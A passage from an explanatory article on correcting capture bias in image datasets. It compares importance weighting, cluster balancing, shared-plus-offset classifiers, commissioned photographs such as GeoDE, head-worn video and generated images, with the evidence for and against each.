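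The effective share of the collection, 17 percent here, depends only on the two distributions. Ten thousand mug pictures gathered in the same way would have an effective size of about 1,690, so a larger collection helps, although it doesn't change the skew. Correcting several skews at once is much harder. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that correcting for another feature never raises the long-run effective share. If dim light were as under-represented as views from above and unrelated to them, the share would fall to 0.169², or just under 3 percent. A thousand pictures would then have an effective size of 29 and include an average of 0.4 pictures of a dimly lit mug seen from above.

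If the collection had no overhead pictures, the weight would be 0.33 divided by zero, which is undefined. Maia Polo and Vicente rule this case out by assuming that anything found in the target distribution can also occur in the collection. Having far more pictures of other kinds does little to make up for the missing ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divided LAION pictures into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings, and trained CLIP models on only one kind. When tested on the other kind, the models did about as badly as networks trained on ImageNet.

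Weighting also works only if it changes what the recogniser learns, and with large networks it may not. Weights influence which training pictures a simple model gets wrong, but a network that fits every training picture has no such errors for them to influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how often a network predicted "dog". After 1,000 passes through the pictures, the predictions no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

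All of the basic networks in that experiment were right on 80 to 85 percent of test pictures. The weights did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but mainly because they had stopped having an effect. A penalty on large network parameters restored some of that effect. This is awkward in practice, because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to how rare a view is. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole categories rather than views within a category, so the mug case could turn out differently. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated their experiments and found consistent results.

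Some developers of web-scale collections change the mix of pictures instead. For *SigLino* (2025), researchers grouped 2.3 billion web images into 20 million clusters by similarity, grouped those into fewer, larger clusters, and drew a balanced set of 200 million images. The same technique reduced 17 billion images to 1.7 billion for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The method in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also repeats pictures of rare subjects. Its developers don't aim for a completely even spread, partly because earlier research had found that CLIP performs fairly well on uneven data.

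This kind of balancing makes rare subjects more likely to be selected, but it aims for variety rather than matching everyday life, where mugs are more common than moose. It also corrects only differences that the clusters pick up. If made and unmade beds fall into the same cluster, drawing evenly from all clusters doesn't change the ratio between them. Discarding pictures is also wasteful in a small collection. Reaching 33 percent overhead views by discarding side views would leave 61 of the 1,000 mug pictures, far fewer than the effective sample size of 169 that weighting gives.

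### Separating the bias from the category

*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method that, unlike weighting, doesn't require an estimate of the everyday distribution. The method treats each collection as a biased sample of one visual world. A car recogniser for any collection should then consist of a part that all collections share and an offset specific to that collection.

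Their recogniser describes a picture as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "car". (These weights apply to features within a picture, not to whole pictures as above.) Let w be the shared weights and Δᵢ the offset for collection i. Picture j of collection i has the description xᵢⱼ and a label yᵢⱼ, which is 1 for a car and −1 for anything else. Training looks for the w and Δᵢ that minimise

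½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² + Σᵢ Σⱼ [ C₁ h(yᵢⱼ w·xᵢⱼ) + C₂ h(yᵢⱼ (w + Δᵢ)·xᵢⱼ) ]

where h(z) = max(0, 1 − z) is the penalty for a wrong or barely right answer. The C₁ term requires the shared weights to work on every collection by themselves. The C₂ term requires the shared weights plus an offset to work on that offset's own collection. The λ term keeps the offsets small, so that they absorb only what the shared weights can't explain. With a very large λ the offsets vanish, and the method becomes ordinary training on all the pictures pooled together.

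Khosla and colleagues trained on three of PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN at a time and tested on the fourth. The categories were birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The shared weights beat ordinary pooled training by 2.8 points of average precision overall. The gain was 0.7 points when the task also included locating the object. The offsets also made sense, since SUN's offset for cars gave great importance to the sky and Caltech-101's favoured cars seen from the side.

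For cars in collections that the recogniser had already trained on, the average scores were:

| Recogniser | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all four collections pooled | 69.9 |
| Shared weights only | 70.9 |
| Shared weights plus the right offset | 74.2 |
| A separate recogniser for each collection | 74.3 |

Dropping the offset therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points compared with a recogniser that can exploit each collection's peculiarities. Anyone who knows which collection a picture came from can put the offset back, but there is no offset for a picture from outside the collections, such as one taken in someone's kitchen.

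Like comparisons between collections, the method can't detect a bias that all the collections share. If every collection shows mugs with the handle on the right, w will include that position as part of the category.

Later tests were less favourable. Tommasi and colleagues ran the original code on cars, cows, dogs and chairs. The code mostly helped with the older hand-designed features, but it usually did worse than pooling all the pictures when the features came from a neural network. They suggest that features which describe pictures in more detail also bring out the differences between collections, leaving less for the shared weights to capture.

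Researchers later developed many other ways to learn from several collections at once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with plain training under identical conditions. On the same four collections that Khosla and colleagues used, the best method scored 78.7 percent and plain training scored 77.4 percent. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average across seven such tests. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this finding with turning the field's attention to careful evaluation.

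Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the test with a version of CLIP that had trained on LAION-400M. Before any further training, they measured how closely CLIP matched each picture to its label, and used this to divide the pictures into well-matched and poorly matched ones. They left out those with the lowest match, many of which had wrong labels. The results for the four collections, in percent correct, were:

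| Recogniser | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 82.4 | 95.9 | 80.2 |
| Plain training on the other three collections | 77.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| Best single method | 83.4 | 92.5 | 80.7 |
| Training that included the test collection | 87.9 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

Plain training on the other three collections made CLIP worse. The best method avoided this but added only half a point on the poorly matched pictures. Training that included the test collection added 12 points, so those pictures can't have been hopelessly hard. With these methods, CLIP mostly kept what it had already learned from the web and learned little new from the other collections.

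The poorly matched pictures also resemble the everyday scenes that web collections lack. In SUN, pictures labelled "car" were more likely to match poorly if they showed historic buildings, with the car presumably small in the frame. In another test set, pictures labelled "bed" tended to match poorly if they showed a child's decorated room rather than just the bed. Teterwak and colleagues found that larger labelled objects generally matched better.

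### Photographs to order

Commissioning new photographs requires only that someone knows what to ask for and will pay for it. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. More than 4,500 paid workers took them with a phone app. Each worker received the name of an object, such as "stove", and sent up to three new photographs, each of a different stove. The company that recruited the workers checked every picture.

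People asked for a photo of a named object have much less reason than usual to choose an attractive one. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that GeoDE's stoves look more used than ImageNet's and that many have one or two burners. The wording of the request still affected the results, as workers sent in too few stoves until the researchers explained that any cooking surface counted.

To test whether GeoDE's pictures differ from scraped ones, the researchers trained a classifier to tell them from a geographically varied selection of Flickr pictures. It was right 96.3 percent of the time. Accuracy was almost the same, 96.1 percent, when Dollar Street replaced the Flickr pictures. Dollar Street wasn't scraped from the web either, so the score can't be a measure of scraping. The collections also differ in their objects and regions. A more convincing comparison used pictures of the same object from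 the same region. The researchers judged by eye that GeoDE overlapped much more with Dollar Street than with the Flickr pictures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the training set at 38,353 pictures but replaced 29,820 ImageNet pictures with GeoDE ones. Accuracy on new GeoDE pictures rose from 66.9 to 87.8 percent. Some of that gain comes only from familiarity with how GeoDE's workers took photographs, so the result on Dollar Street matters more. Accuracy there rose from 60 to 69 percent over 13 categories, or from 67 to 74 if each category counts equally. It rose most for light fixtures, from 36 to 63 percent, but fell for dustbins (76 to 68), stoves (89 to 85) and medicine (80 to 78). This is the best evidence here that a remedy works outside its own collection. They do not report how the new recogniser did on ImageNet, so it is unknown how much ordinary accuracy was lost, if any.

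The photographs cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost $432 million, so commissioned pictures can't replace web-scale collections, but they can fill a known gap cheaply. Adding 463 overhead views to the 1,000 mugs would raise the share of such views to 33 percent for about $500, and all 1,463 pictures would then count equally. Doing the same for a thousand categories would cost half a million dollars, and someone would first have to find out which views each category lacked. A handful of new pictures may also make little difference, as the fine-tuning experiment on ObjectNet showed.

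GeoDE's instructions introduced a capture bias of their own. Workers had to photograph a single, unobstructed object in the foreground, in good light, filling at least a quarter of the picture. These rules help in comparing stoves around the world, but they also describe an iconic photograph. GeoDE therefore corrects which objects enter a collection and where they come from, but largely preserves the way photographers show them.

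### Video from head-worn cameras

A head-worn camera keeps recording whether or not the view is worth a photograph, so it captures the small, dim and half-hidden objects that GeoDE's rules exclude, seen from wherever the wearer happens to be. This assumes that the wearers live like everyone else. The BabyView studies from 2025 and 2026 found the unusual angles, partial views and clutter that web photographs lack. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that initial training on more scenes with several objects might improve recognition, and household video is full of such scenes. Both points give reason to expect a benefit but don't measure it, because the BabyView counts describe the footage and don't show how well a recogniser trained on it would perform.

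The effective sample size is a problem here too, because frames from one home resemble each other. If a sample of n frames contains m from each home, and r is the correlation between frames from the same home, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

The 2025 study used about 3.2 million frames from 31 children, or roughly 103,000 per child. If r were 0.1 for room tidiness, for example, the footage would give about as much information on tidiness as 310 independent pictures. Recording each child for twice as long would barely change that number, while recruiting twice as many families would double it.

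Home video also needs labels, and automatic detectors are probably least reliable on the unusual views that make it valuable. A recogniser trained on home video alone would also be much less accurate on a test like ImageNet's, which includes categories that rarely appear in home video, such as the tench, a freshwater fish.

### Rendered and generated images

Rendering offers complete control over the view. From a three-dimensional model of a mug, a program can produce correctly labelled images at any azimuth and elevation, in any proportion. The method depends on three-dimensional models that are realistic and varied enough, and variety was the weak point in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues. Training AlexNet on objects rendered in odd poses helped it with those objects but hardly at all with others of the same kinds.

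An image generator can draw a different bus each time, and it needs only a caption. *PolyGen* (2026) describes a method for training vision-language models entirely on images from several generators. Its developers first produced 100 million captions, in which a few common subjects appeared far more often than the rest. They removed duplicates and then thinned out the common subjects. If a subject c appears in count(c) captions, its sampling probability is

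min(1, t / count(c))

with t set to 30. A subject with 300,000 captions gets a probability of 1 in 10,000, while one with 20 captions gets a probability of 1. This left 13.1 million captions.

Balanced captions do not guarantee balanced pictures. If m(c) is the share of caption c and g(x | c) is the chance that a generator draws picture x for it, the generated collection has the distribution

Σ m(c) g(x | c)

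where the sum runs over all captions. Thinning out the captions changes m, but it leaves g as the generator learned it. A caption such as "a mug on a table" leaves the position of the handle and the height of the camera to the generator, which will tend to fill them in as its own training pictures did.

Image generators tend to draw clocks at ten past ten. If this tendency comes from advertising photographs, it suggests how strongly generators can inherit a skew from their training images. Using several generators evens out only the tendencies that differ between them. Cazzaniga found the ten-past-ten tendency in both older and current generators, so a mixture of them would probably have it too.

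More specific captions are not a reliable fix, because Cazzaniga's generators often drew the wrong times even when the request specified them. A picture captioned "a clock at 2:35" with hands at ten past ten is worse than no picture, because a model trained on it learns the wrong label. A program could filter out such mistakes reliably only if it could already read clocks, and human checkers would have to be paid. Supplying a drawing of the dials helped a great deal in the same experiment. This method combines rendering with generation, since the drawing fixes the geometry and the generator adds realistic detail.

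Correction can work when people control the property that matters. For example, further training on images of clocks with more evenly spread times made one model's mistaken "10:10" answers much rarer. Images of bedrooms are harder to correct, because a developer has to decide how many should be untidy, and what untidy looks like, without knowing the proportions in real homes.

### A new collection brings a new bias

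Torralba and Efros object to all attempts at building a better collection on the grounds that each generation has had much the same biases, "though differently manifested". They describe the field's history as a series of reactions. COIL-100's household objects were a reaction to research that relied on simple geometric models, and professional stock photographs were a reaction to COIL-100's black backgrounds. The makers of Caltech-101 turned to the web partly to escape the polish of stock photographs, and LabelMe's makers wanted complex scenes instead of Caltech's single centred objects. ImageNet and SUN were a response to collections that were too small.

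Ramaswamy and colleagues needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to train a recogniser that matched one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures when both were tested on Dollar Street. When the test used GeoDE, all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures were not enough to match 250 from GeoDE. They conclude that a GeoDE picture is more useful for training. But both results also show a large advantage from training on the same collection as the test, even though both collections were meant to show ordinary objects around the world.

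No collection will be neutral, but correcting the skew can still help. Training on GeoDE improved recognition on Dollar Street, a collection with different photographers and rules, so at least part of what the recogniser learned was about objects rather than about GeoDE. A commissioned collection also comes with written instructions, which show what it leaves out. GeoDE's objects had to be well lit and unobstructed, so researchers can commission dim, cluttered pictures to supplement it. Web-scraped collections have no comparable record of why people uploaded their photographs.

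To find out whether any of these remedies works in everyday life, researchers would need a test set of randomly chosen, ordinary scenes. It could be small. At GeoDE's price per image, 10,000 pictures would cost about $11,000. It would be harder to choose homes and moments at random and to persuade people to photograph the room without tidying it first.
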